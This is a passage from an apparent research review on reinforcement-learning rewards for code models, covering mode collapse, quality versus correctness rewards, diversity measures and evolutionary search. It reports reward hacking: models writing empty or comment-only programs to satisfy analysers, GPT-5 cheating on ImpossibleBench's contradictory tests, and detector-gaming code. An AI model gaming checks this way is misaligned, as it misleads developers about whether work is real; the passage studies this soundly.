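The equation supports a weaker claim than the one Sinha and colleagues make. Suppose a learner starts with correct loops at 30%, correct recursions at 20% and failures at 50%. By the time failures fall to 1%, loops have risen from 60% to about 83% of the correct programs, even though both styles earn the same reward. But if every attempt had been correct from the start, *a* would be zero for both styles and their shares would not change. The shift happens only while there are worse outcomes, and it slows as they disappear.

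Sinha and colleagues also say that the result holds for any optimisation algorithm, with or without a KL penalty. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the starting odds between equally rewarded outcomes. The result also depends on how the learner updates. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training so that an outcome's probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its advantage. The extra factor p then disappears, and GRPO preserves the odds among correct solutions. In the same framework, STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, still has a winner-takes-all dynamic. A real language model matches neither description exactly, because an update that makes one program more likely also changes the probability of thousands of similar programs.

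Even in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's version, nothing restores the odds once they have moved, and training on small samples moves them by chance. This is mathematically close to a standard model in population genetics, in which a gene variant with no advantage can take over by chance. In the simplest form of that model, a variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so a style at 10% would displace the others in about one run in ten. This would fit the 1-or-2 experiment, where most but not all runs ended on the answer that was more likely at the start.

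A KL penalty should pull the odds back toward the original model's, but at small β the pull may be too weak. Dymetman tested this with a model small enough to calculate exactly, without sampling noise. The model wrote three-symbol sequences using 0, 1 and 2, and a sequence passed if its first and last symbols matched. It chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it could not represent the ideal mix of the nine valid sequences. At β = 0.2, 000, 111 and 222 together had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. A version that could represent the ideal mix also collapsed when β was small. A toy model with 27 possible outputs is weak evidence of how large the effect is in a language model, but it confirms that training may not reach the theoretical optimum.

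### Two corrections

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the advantage of being common, so training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward (pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ). The styles that score 0.90 and 0.80 would end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%. The method estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group. If a correct answer earns 1 and a group contains seven correct loops and one correct recursion, each loop's reward becomes 1/(7/8), or about 1.14, while the recursion's becomes 8. With four of each, every reward becomes 2 and neither style gains.

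HypoSpace is a benchmark of puzzles with a known list of valid answers. After training with ordinary GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model found 16% of the valid answers on causal graphs, 32% on three-dimensional structures and 10% on Boolean expressions. Training with the correction raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. The comparison did not include the model before training, so it does not show how much variety ordinary GRPO had removed.

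This method is harder to apply to programs or essays, because almost every sample is a new text. If all eight programs in a group differ in some detail, each has a share of one-eighth, so the method multiplies every reward by eight and standardisation cancels the change. The method therefore needs a rule for which programs count as the same outcome. If programs with different variable names count as different outcomes, the method will reward new names. Proportional sharing also keeps poor work in the output. A program that scores 0.40 would appear half as often as one that scores 0.80, and a hundred different programs that each score 0.10 would together outnumber both.

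GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in another way. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold and picks as an anchor z the output above it that the starting model was most likely to write. Every other output y above the threshold gets the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Putting this into the KL formula makes π*(y) equal to π*(z), so all outputs above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum. In the 1-or-2 task, many of the MARA runs kept a nearly even balance. The results on open-ended requests to a chat model were less clear. Two versions of MARA produced averages of 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.25. Neither version beat GRPO on a measure of variety in meaning, and all the trained models scored below the untrained one.

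MARA equalises individual outputs rather than styles, so a style that allows many small variations would still get a larger share. Both corrections also give extra reward to rare outputs that score well, so if the score has a loophole the model seldom uses, they would encourage the model to use it more.

### Pass/fail thresholds and continuous scores

A continuous score ranks acceptable solutions, while a pass/fail threshold treats them equally. In the earlier `all_even` example, suppose the illustrative scores are rescaled to 0.7 for the loop, 0.9 for the recursion and 1.0 for the library call, with starting shares of 50%, 20% and 30%. With the continuous score and β = 0.1, the optimum is 6% loops, 18% recursions and 75% library calls. With a threshold of 0.7, all three versions pass and their shares don't change. The choice of threshold also affects which styles remain, since raising it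 to 0.9 removes the loop and leaves 40% recursions and 60% library calls.

A threshold also removes some of the reward for gaming the score. The awkward `while` version scores 1.0, which under the continuous score multiplies its odds relative to the plain loop by 20. With a threshold of 0.7, both versions pass, so the awkward one is neither favoured nor discouraged.

The main drawback of a threshold is that it discards information. If the library call really is easier to read, a model that only has to pass will not learn to prefer it. Sometimes a developer wants the model to choose the same option every time. A commenter on Turner and Einhorn's post gave the example of a warehouse robot choosing between shelving a box and possibly injuring a co-worker. A threshold handles that case if the dangerous action fails, but it cannot rank two safe actions.

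Pass/fail scores can also slow learning, because a group in which every attempt fails provides no signal. Chen, in a student report for Stanford's course CS224R, compared a sparse reward with a denser one. The denser reward raised pass@1 from 41.2% to 50.4%, but pass@16 was slightly lower (62.0% against 63.6%). Chen attributes this to mode collapse, which fits the theory, but a gap of 1.6 points in one student project is weak evidence.

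A developer can reward both correctness and style by giving 1 for passing, 0 for failing and a style bonus of at most 0.02. At β = 0.1, passing multiplies a program's odds by about 22,000 and the full bonus multiplies them by only 1.2, so the model would nearly always write working code and would favour the preferred style only slightly. GRPO would undo this balance whenever all the programs in a group pass, because dividing by the group's standard deviation then inflates the bonus. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation would keep the bonus small.

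## What models learn when code-quality scores are rewarded

In training experiments, rewarding a high code-quality score alone has very different effects from also rewarding passing tests. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. Its system, REAL, rewards a model for code that is free of reported defects and passes its tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues also trained models on each reward alone.

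### Rewarding clean code alone

REAL checks maintainability with MyPy, a static analyser that looks for missing or contradictory type annotations in Python. The quality reward is 1 if MyPy reports nothing and 0 otherwise. In one example, a model wrote a temperature-conversion function that declared the temperature to be text and then did arithmetic on it. MyPy reported that contradiction and a missing annotation for the function's result. The missing annotation is closer to a formality, but the contradiction is a real fault because the function fails if a caller passes text, as declared.

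In early runs with the quality reward alone, on a security dataset called PurpleLLaMA, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which left the analyser nothing to report. Yao and colleagues then compared the rewards on APPS+, a set of algorithmic problems, 2,038 for training and 519 for testing. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest of their three Qwen2.5-Coder models (0.5 and 7 billion parameters). "Clean" means that MyPy reported nothing.

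| Model and reward | Correct | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B, quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B, tests and quality | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B, tests and quality | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

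Training with the quality reward alone raised the small model's number of clean programs from 113 to 518 out of 519. The number that were both clean and correct fell from 26 to 23, so the whole increase came from programs that did not work. Under the same reward, the 7B model's correctness fell by only 2.5 points, and its share of programs that were both clean and correct rose fivefold.

The difference probably arose because more of the large model's clean programs worked at the start. According to Dymetman's analysis of pass/fail scores, training with a very light KL penalty should ideally produce the starting model with its failures removed. Before training, 23% of the small model's clean programs were correct, compared with 68% of the large model's. Rewarding clean programs therefore mostly reinforced working code in the large model and broken code in the small one. These percentages are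 rough because they pool easy and hard problems. But the small model ended at 4%, far below 23%, so it must have moved towards clean programs that do not work, rather than just dropping the ones MyPy flagged. The empty programs came from the security tasks, and the failures on APPS+ may have taken another form.

Kadam collects similar cases. In PurpCode, a project that trains models to write secure code, models given a pass/fail reward learned that writing no code always counts as secure. Skopin and Kotelnikov used penalties from the analyser Ruff as the only reward, and their small models wrote shorter programs that were no more correct. Similar behaviour can occur without training. In a study by Islam and colleagues, models repeatedly revised programs in response to code metrics, and some deleted the code. The empty result had a perfect Maintainability Index and no code smells.

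Rewarding only quality does not always have this result. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, which refines a whole program over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. After training on Pylint's score alone, it solved 67.1% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. The lead was less than a point on two other benchmarks. Test results gave the model little to learn from, because nearly all its early attempts at hard problems failed.

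Pylint's quality scores may explain only a small part of the HumanEval result. A model rewarded only for producing code in the right format scored 65.2%. Ouyang and colleagues also counted a problem as solved only if all three attempts passed, which favours consistency. A model with a 50% chance of passing each problem would score 12.5% on this measure, while one that always passes the same half of the problems would score 50%. Some of the gain could therefore come from less varied output.

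Pylint's default scoring formula may have helped to prevent a collapse into trivial programs. It divides penalties by the number of statements, so a one-statement program with a single style message scores 0 out of 10, while a twenty-statement program with the same message scores 9.5. If the reward kept that formula, trivial programs would have had little advantage. MyPy's pass/fail check doesn't adjust for program length, so it offers no such protection.

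### Adding a correctness term

REAL's full reward, the hybrid, is

r = α r_quality + (1 − α) r_function,

where r_function is the share of unit tests that a program passes. A program that does not run gets −1. With the two terms averaged (α = 0.5), a clean program that passes no tests scores 0.5 and a clean, correct one scores 1. On APPS+ the hybrid reversed the small model's loss of correctness and took it well above its starting level. It made less difference to the 7B model, which had lost little under the quality reward.

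Passing tests is also a flawed proxy for code quality. Yao and colleagues built a second dataset, SafeSQL, to test for SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input become part of a database command. When they trained the 7B model on test results alone, the share of correct programs rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share with no detected flaw fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. With the hybrid reward, 85.9% of programs were correct and the detector found no flaws in any of them. The test set had only 85 tasks, but the fall under test-only training is far too large to be chance. Developers who remove the quality term to prevent empty programs may therefore get a model that writes insecure code.

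Adding the two terms together still lets one compensate for the other. At α = 0.5, a clean program that fails every test gets the same reward as a correct program with one missing annotation. The reward that Robeyns and Aitchison used puts even more weight on quality:

r = 0.2 r_format + 0.3 r_correct + 0.5 r_quality,

where r_format checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code and r_quality is their 1/(1 + W) score. A well-formatted program with no findings that fails every test scores 0.70. One that passes every test but has two low-severity findings scores 0.67, so the reward ranks the broken program higher.

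The researchers used GRPO to train three small models on 200 Python problems. They generated the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro because standard benchmark problems were too simple to separate good code from bad. For comparison, they trained the same models without the quality term in the reward. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Quality score without → with the quality term | Test pass rate without → with the quality term |
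|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness holds for the two 3B models but not for OLMo, which lost more than a quarter of its test passes. OLMo's reward still rose overall because quality is weighted more heavily than correctness. Its gain in quality added 0.5 × 0.073, or 0.037, while its loss of correctness subtracted 0.3 × 0.088, or 0.026.

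Weak models have a further problem under GRPO. If 5% of a model's programs work and the rest pass no tests, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will contain no working program. The correctness term is then zero for every program in the group, so only formatting and quality determine which programs training makes more likely. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, fewer than one group in a thousand contains no working program. The losses in OLMo and in REAL's smallest model fit this pattern, although REAL uses a different training algorithm (PPO) and its smallest model lost correctness only when the reward had no correctness term.

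A stricter method is to use a gate, which gives no credit for quality unless the program works. Kadam describes a repair loop by Blyth and colleagues that returned findings from Pylint and the security analyser Bandit to GPT-4o. Any revision that failed a test received a score of minus infinity. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. AutoSafeCoder, which Kadam counts among the systems without such a gate, reduced the share of flagged programs from 49% to 36%, but its pass rate on HumanEval fell from 90.9% to 87.8%.

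A correctness gate can't catch problems that its tests miss. ImpossibleBench gives models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers would pass any correctness gate, but Kadam points out that it would be impossible to maintain.

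### What human reviewers add

Tests can catch an empty program, but they cannot show whether people find code better when its quality score rises. Robeyns and Aitchison therefore showed annotators pairs of solutions from the two versions of the Qwen model, in random order and without saying which model wrote each one. The annotators chose the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval: 71.6% to 84.3%).

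In one published pair of outputs, the model trained without the quality term imported a module it never used and added an error handler that could never run, because every index was within the list. The quality-trained model left out both, added type annotations and computed the sum in a single expression. Its version is easier to read overall, although it includes an unnecessary check for an empty list.

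The annotators' preference makes it unlikely that the Qwen model was simply gaming the analysers. But they may have been responding to correctness as well as quality, since that model also passed more tests than its counterpart and they may have noticed bugs. They judged the code by reading it, which favours visible signs of care such as type annotations, and did not have to change it. They also compared only Qwen's programs, although a human check was most needed for OLMo, which lost correctness.

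In another case that Kadam reviews, a system called CORE uses a language model to fix problems reported by the analyser CodeQL and discards revisions that still trigger a warning. Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed. Each revision had only one reviewer, so some rejections may reflect personal taste, but the rate is high for code that the analyser had accepted.

Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward, so their clean rates of 92% to 96% show that training achieved what it rewarded. Code can also pass the type check in MyPy's ordinary settings if everything is annotated as `Any`, which turns off most type checking. A human reviewer would notice that at once.

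### Comparison with extra sampling

Even when an improvement is real, the technique credited with it may have contributed little. A system that writes a program, reads an analyser's report and revises the program three times uses four model calls. A fair comparison would let the plain model write four programs and keep the best. Few studies make that comparison, so Kadam ran it alongside his review.

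The review is a single-author preprint dated October 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, screened the titles and abstracts and extracted most of the data, and the author reviewed its decisions. A colleague from the author's company checked random samples without seeing the model's answers. The colleague agreed with 91% of the screening decisions but only 79% of the entries on whether a technique had helped or harmed, so the review's counts are approximate. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they targeted, so in most of them a technique that removes warnings could have made code slower or harder to read without anyone noticing.

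The re-evaluation ran ten techniques on four models. The reference technique is best-of-n, which here discards programs that fail the prompt's example tests and ranks the rest by their analyser findings, weighted by severity. The analyser loop gives the model up to three findings per round from Pylint, Bandit and Safety (a tool that checks for vulnerable packages). The loop keeps a revision only if the example tests pass and the number of findings falls. The table shows the number of maintainability issues SonarQube counted per 1,000 lines and a judge's marks, from 1 to 5, for readability and maintainability.

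| Model | Issues: one call | Issues: best-of-4 | Issues: loop | Judge: one call | Judge: best-of-4 | Judge: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as best-of-4, but the judge scored the loop's code lower on all four models. The judge scored it higher than code from a single call on three of the four, so the loop usually improved the code, but by less than best-of-4 did. SonarQube's counts are not independent of the loop, because in this set-up SonarQube also took in reports from the tools that drove the loop.

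The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test. A second judge from another company, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the loop below best-of-4, and the gap was clear for three of the models. Kadam and a colleague rated several hundred programs and found no clear difference. The loop averaged 0.14 points below best-of-4, with a margin of error of about 0.26. It seems safe to say that the loop's large lead in issue counts did not carry over to human or model judgements, but it is less certain that its code was worse.

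Other comparisons show the same gap between a tool's own counts and independent measures. A security loop called FDSP returns Bandit's reports to the model. With GPT-4, it reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 32.7 percentage points when measured with Bandit, but by 10.2 points when measured with CodeQL.

Kadam also trained the two Gemma models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a program only if it passed its tests and had no analyser findings. With best-of-4 sampling after training, issues fell to 12.9 and 14.0 per 1,000 lines, well below the untrained models' best-of-4 figures. On measures the analysers do not compute (complexity, the judge's marks and security tests), the trained models were clearly better in one of eight comparisons and no different in the other seven. Training with this reward did not produce the collapse seen in REAL's smallest model, but Kadam did not train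 on a quality-only reward, so the experiment cannot show whether requiring programs to pass their tests prevented a collapse.

The effect on correctness depends on the benchmark. After this training, the larger Gemma model scored 7.7 points lower on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, than it had with a single call beforehand. The analyser loop lowered the same model's score by 9.9 points. Neither the training nor the loop made a detectable difference on programming contests held after the models' training data ended. The results may differ because the models saw HumanEval+ solutions during training, or because a model that already scores 96% has more room to fall than to rise. The contest results are less precise, so losses of up to about six points could have gone undetected.

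Kadam compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 improved on a single call. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, only one technique was better on the main measure of its target by more than the margin of error, and 22 were worse. That one was CodeChain, which has a model revise its own code to build solutions from reusable parts, but with 66 comparisons, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

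REAL was one of the 66 techniques. Kadam's implementation reproduced its published quality rate almost exactly (83.1% against 82.9%) but did not clearly beat best-of-n. This counts less against REAL because a trained model needs only one call per program, while best-of-n used about four. The comparison also favours best-of-n for the 15 techniques that target maintainability, because their main measure was Pylint's score and best-of-n used Pylint's findings to choose its programs.

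That advantage does not apply to security, where the main measure was the share of programs that both work and resist attack. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of the 29 security techniques produced fewer programs that a rule-based detector flagged. Only 6 produced more programs that both worked and were secure, so removing what a detector looks for is evidently easier than writing secure code.

### Variety among the solutions

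None of these experiments measured how varied a model's solutions are, so they don't show whether rewarding maintainability reduces that variety. The form of each reward gives some idea of what to expect.

REAL's type check has little reason to favour one approach. The loop, the recursion and the library version of `all_even` all fail it for the same reason, a missing type annotation. All three pass once their first line reads:

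```python
def all_even(numbers: list[int]) -> bool:
```

A model could raise its share of clean programs from 22% to 96% largely through changes of this kind. Its programs would look more alike, but the mix of algorithms could stay the same. The correctness half of the reward may narrow that mix for separate reasons.

The score used by Robeyns and Aitchison is more likely to concentrate output, because it ranks programs that all work. A first low-severity finding lowers the total reward by 0.25, and their β of 0.001 is far too small to keep the model using a style that triggers one. In the published pair of solutions, the quality-trained model replaced an explicit loop with a call to `sum`, the same kind of change that Ruff's rule encourages for `all_even`. One pair cannot establish a trend, and the change was an improvement in that case.

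Style training can also target many styles at once. MPCoder, another system in Kadam's review, trains one model to write Java in each user's individual style. On one dataset, its score for matching those styles rose from 46.3 to 66.2, while the share of correct programs on a separate benchmark fell from 30.5% to 26.2%. The style score covers things like naming and layout, so a model could match every user's style and still solve a given problem with the same algorithm for every user.

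## How training and program search narrow the solutions models write

Language models solve programming problems in fewer ways than people do. Training a model to pass tests tends to narrow the range a little further. A search that repeatedly rewrites its own best programs can also narrow it, unless its designers take steps to preserve variety.

### Model solutions compared with human ones

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write C++ solutions to 1,000 competition problems, with 50 attempts at each. They kept the programs that passed the tests and computed a Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct items a set contains. To compare programs, they used a model trained on judges' verdicts about whether two solutions use different algorithms. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most varied of the 24 models, averaged 4.84, compared with 14.27 for the human solutions.

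Those two scores give a ratio of 34%, but the sets differ in size, with about 43 correct programs per problem for Gemini and 27 for people. A larger set has more chances to include something new, so the comparison favours the model. When Jangra and Muresan drew equal numbers from both sides, about 25 per problem, the scores were 4.18 and 13.29, which gives the 31% ratio they report.

The percentage depends heavily on sample size. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weakest model in the study, scored 3.04 against 3.59 for people, or 85%. It had only about eight correct programs for each problem it could solve, and a set of eight programs cannot score above 8. A high percentage for a weak model therefore doesn't show that the model is inventive.

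The way Jangra and Muresan built the benchmark probably widens the gap. They chose problems for which they could find two human solutions with different algorithms. They also reduced a median of 185 human submissions per problem to about 26 without explaining how, and if they favoured dissimilar programs, the human score is too high. The similarity measure agrees only moderately with the judges (an AUC of 0.73), so it may count some personal coding habits as differences in algorithm. These problems make the exact ratio uncertain, but their effects would have to be very large to account for a threefold gap.

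It is also uneven to compare one model with many programmers. Pooling the output of all 24 models makes the comparison fairer, but it raised the score only to 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the best single model under the same conditions. The models seem to tend to use the same approaches. When a problem had two known approaches, they more often used the one that more people had used (a correlation of 0.70).

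### What prompting recovers

Much of the missing variety is available on request. Jangra and Muresan tried several ways of asking Gemma 4 31B for it:

| Method | Vendi score | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 4.75 | 76.8% |
| More random sampling (temperature 1.2 instead of 0.8) | 5.31 | 76.4% |
| Five solutions in one reply | 8.88 | 73.0% |
| Showing earlier solutions and asking for a fundamentally different one | 10.97 | 74.2% |

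Showing models earlier solutions worked best. With this method, variety reached 70.5% of the human score on the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs each from humans and models, using 25 from each group. Gemma's correctness fell only slightly. The weaker Phi-4's variety score rose only from 3.33 to 4.31, while its share of correct programs fell from 31% to 24%.

Some approaches remained hard to obtain even when the prompt named them. A model's programs matched the requested approach 94% of the time when it was the one the model already favoured, and 35% of the time when it was the other one, up from 15% without the instruction. Differences in data structure were even harder to obtain. Where two human solutions differed only in data structure, ten programs from Gemma's best method covered both on 23% of the problems, while ten human programs did so on 80%.

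*DivAlgo* covers finished models only, so it can't show whether training removed the variety or the models never had it.

### Before and after training on tests

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each of three sets of Python problems: the short exercises in MBPP and the contest problems in Code-Contest and TACO. They sampled 200 programs for each test problem. The 915 test problems and three models gave 2,745 comparisons.

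They measured similarity with JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that largely ignores renamed variables and layout changes. Diversity is one minus the average similarity, so it runs from 0 for copies to 1 for programs with nothing in common. The table shows how diversity changed under four rewards, along with the average change in pass@1 and pass@100 in percentage points.

| Reward | Diversity fell | Diversity rose | Mean change | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
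|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.2% | 36.1% | −0.046 | +9.5 | +10.6 |
| Pass@k | 32.4% | 66.9% | +0.123 | +4.5 | +12.4 |
| PKPO, a variant of pass@k | 38.9% | 60.0% | +0.083 | +7.2 | +15.5 |
| Correctness plus JPlag diversity | 22.6% | 77.4% | +0.298 | +16.4 | +17.3 |

Correctness-only training lowered diversity more often than it raised it, but the average fall was small, and diversity rose in more than a third of the comparisons. Pass@100 also rose, so the models had not lost variety they needed to solve these problems.

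Part of the fall in diversity may come from models making fewer kinds of mistakes, rather than from a narrower range of working solutions, because the figures include programs that fail. Le Bronnec and colleagues also report diversity among passing programs, but only for the trained models, so it can't be compared with diversity before training. They rewarded models for passing tests rather than for style, and no published study appears to have made the same comparison with a maintainability score.

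### Why pass@k rewards preserve variety

Correctness-only training gives credit to every program that passes. If seven of ten attempts are working loops, it reinforces all seven. A pass@k reward gives the whole group one point if any program in it passes, and credits each program only with the difference it makes:

Aᵢ = max rⱼ over all j − max rⱼ over all j except i,

where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The seven loops now get nothing, because the group would have succeeded without any one of them. A program earns credit only when it is the sole success.

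A success is rarely the only one in its group on easy problems. If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that a given success is the only one in a group of ten is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, the chance is 63%. Training therefore concentrates on problems where success is still unusual, and almost stops on a problem once the model can solve it fairly reliably, before a favourite solution has displaced the others. Le Bronnec and colleagues used refinements of this rule that work on the same principle. PKPO, for example, averages the credit over many subsets of a larger group.

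The pass@k training rule does not reward variety directly, because two successes cancel each other's credit even when they use different algorithms. It also improves a model's reliability less than correctness-only training does, which explains the smaller gain in pass@1. For Olmo 3 7B on Code-Contest, pass@1 was 7.4% after pass@k training and 14.5% after correctness-only training.

Some of the added variety also consists of programs that don't work. After pass@k training on Code-Contest, Qwen3-4B's programs formed the equivalent of 48 equally large groups of near-duplicates, but its passing programs formed only 3.3. After correctness-only training, the figures were 2.7 for all programs and 2.0 for passing ones. Working solutions were more varied after pass@k training, but the difference was much smaller than it was across all programs.

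### A reward against near-duplicates

Le Bronnec and colleagues also rewarded diversity directly by adding the group's JPlag diversity to the correctness reward. Each program's credit is the group's diversity with that program minus its diversity without it.

Suppose a group contains three identical loops and one recursion that has nothing in common with them. Three of the six pairs differ, so the diversity is 0.5. Removing the recursion would lower it to 0, so the recursion gets +0.5. Removing one of the loops would raise it to 0.67, so each loop gets −0.17.

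Most groups in the experiments had 32 programs, which makes the effect of any one program much smaller. One odd program alongside 31 identical ones would score about 0.065 more on diversity than each of them. Le Bronnec and colleagues tried weights of up to 6 for the diversity term, which would raise that advantage to about 0.4. They scored passing the tests as 1 and failing as −1, a difference of 2 before any rescaling, so an unusual program that failed would still score lower than an ordinary one that passed. When every program in a group passes, only diversity separates their scores, so training favours the rarer solutions.

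The results were far better on MBPP than on contest problems. On MBPP, Qwen3-8B had a pass@1 of 90.0% and a diversity of 0.93, compared with 79.1% and 0.31 after correctness-only training. On Code-Contest, pass@10 was 1 to 4 points higher for the three models, and Olmo's pass@1 was slightly lower. The higher pass@10 may be because a model that tries different approaches can find a working program when its most common approach fails. The large improvement in single attempts on unseen MBPP problems is harder to explain. Le Bronnec and colleagues warn that weak tests can reward programs that do not fully solve a task, so the contest results seem a safer guide to what the method can do.

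They publish three of the trained models' answers to an MBPP problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. One builds a set of reachable sums, another fills in a table and the third searches recursively. The approaches do differ, but the recursive program steps backwards whenever two neighbouring numbers are equal, so for the list [5, 5] and a total of 3 it calls itself endlessly. Tests would catch this fault only if they included a list of that kind.

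The choice of diversity measure also mattered. In a shorter comparison on MBPP, a reward based on the Vendi score of code embeddings had almost no effect, even on the Vendi score. Penalising programs for sharing words raised pass@10 from 85% to 96%, close to the 99% achieved with JPlag. When Le Bronnec and colleagues rewarded JPlag diversity alone, diversity rose quickly and the programs stopped working. Yao and colleagues similarly got empty programs when they rewarded clean code alone.

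### Mutation without selection

An evolutionary search can narrow the variety of programs without any training, because it repeatedly uses the model to modify its own output. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this without a score in *Mutation Without Variation*. They gave a model a short program that steers an agent around a grid and asked for a modified version. They then asked the model to modify that version, and continued for 300 steps, accepting every valid program.

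The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons. A skeleton keeps a program's control flow and replaces the details with placeholders, so "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" and "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward" have the same skeleton. They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. The median chain visited about ten skeletons, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 skeletons per chain in the same language, so the language allowed many more structures than the model's chains visited.

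The instruction made a great difference:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

Each of these figures is an average over 30 chains. A model that keeps the same skeleton when asked for a small mutation is arguably following its instructions, and the classical operator was free to make much larger changes. But small steps alone would not bring a chain back to where it started. In one chain that Gurkan and colleagues publish, the model alternated between two programs for most of the 300 steps.

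Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in a chain, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301, with 225 skeletons. Each model had only one chain per instruction, so the ranking is uncertain, but the highest figures show that repeated rewriting does not always converge. The experiment used a tiny artificial language, and models' habits may be stronger or weaker in Python, which is far more common in their training data.

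### What selection by a score adds

Selection can narrow a population even when mutation does not. Suppose a search holds 32 programs, keeps the best 16 in each generation and makes two modified copies of each. If one program's descendants always stay in the top half, even by a small margin, they number 2 after one generation, 4 after two and 32 after five, when every program in the search descends from that one ancestor.

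Selection might also counteract a model's habits by discarding the programs the model keeps writing. Gurkan and colleagues leave this open and point to a mixed result in *Digital Red Queen* (2026). That study evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. Over successive rounds, the programs became more alike in behaviour but not in code.

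Whether the surviving solutions are any good depends on the score. This problem arose before language models in search-based refactoring, where a tool tries changes to a program's structure and keeps those that improve its design metrics. Simons, Singer and White surveyed software professionals for *Search-Based Refactoring: Metrics Are Not Enough* (2015) and found little or no correlation between such metrics and the engineers' opinions of the code. A search guided by those metrics can therefore settle on a design that engineers do not consider an improvement. Keeping ten high-scoring designs instead of one would give engineers more choice but would not improve the metrics.

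### How MAP-Elites and islands work

Many systems protect variety with MAP-Elites, a method that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It keeps the best program of each kind instead of the best programs overall. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses it to evolve training questions, sets out the procedure. For programs, it works like this:

1. The designer chooses features that describe a program, such as length and complexity, and divides each into ranges. The combinations form a grid of cells.
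2. The system places some starting programs in their cells.
3. It picks a program from the grid, often at random, and has a language model modify it.
4. It scores the new program and finds its cell.
5. If the cell is empty, or the new program scores higher than the one already there, the new program takes the cell. Otherwise the system discards it. It then returns to step 3.

A program therefore competes only with others in its cell. In the `all_even` example, a search that kept only the highest-scoring program would keep the library call (10 points) and drop the recursion (9) and the loop (7). A grid with separate cells for loops, recursion and library calls would keep all three. But the grid doesn't prevent gaming within a cell. The awkward `while` version is also a loop and scores 10, so it would replace the plain loop.

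The features also determine which kinds of variety survive. *RankEvolve* (2026), a system that searches for better retrieval algorithms, arranges programs by code length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. The loop and the recursion could easily fall in the same cell of such a grid, and the recursion would then displace the loop.

A second kind of protection is to divide the programs among several separate searches, called islands, so a high scorer on one island can't immediately take over the others. The system occasionally copies some of the best programs to neighbouring islands. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), which evolves programs that shorten prompts, uses six islands in a ring. Each island has a grid of 48 cells, defined by the complexity of the code and how much it compresses a prompt, which allows up to 288 programs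 in total. Every three generations, the top 15% of each island's programs migrate to the two islands next to it.

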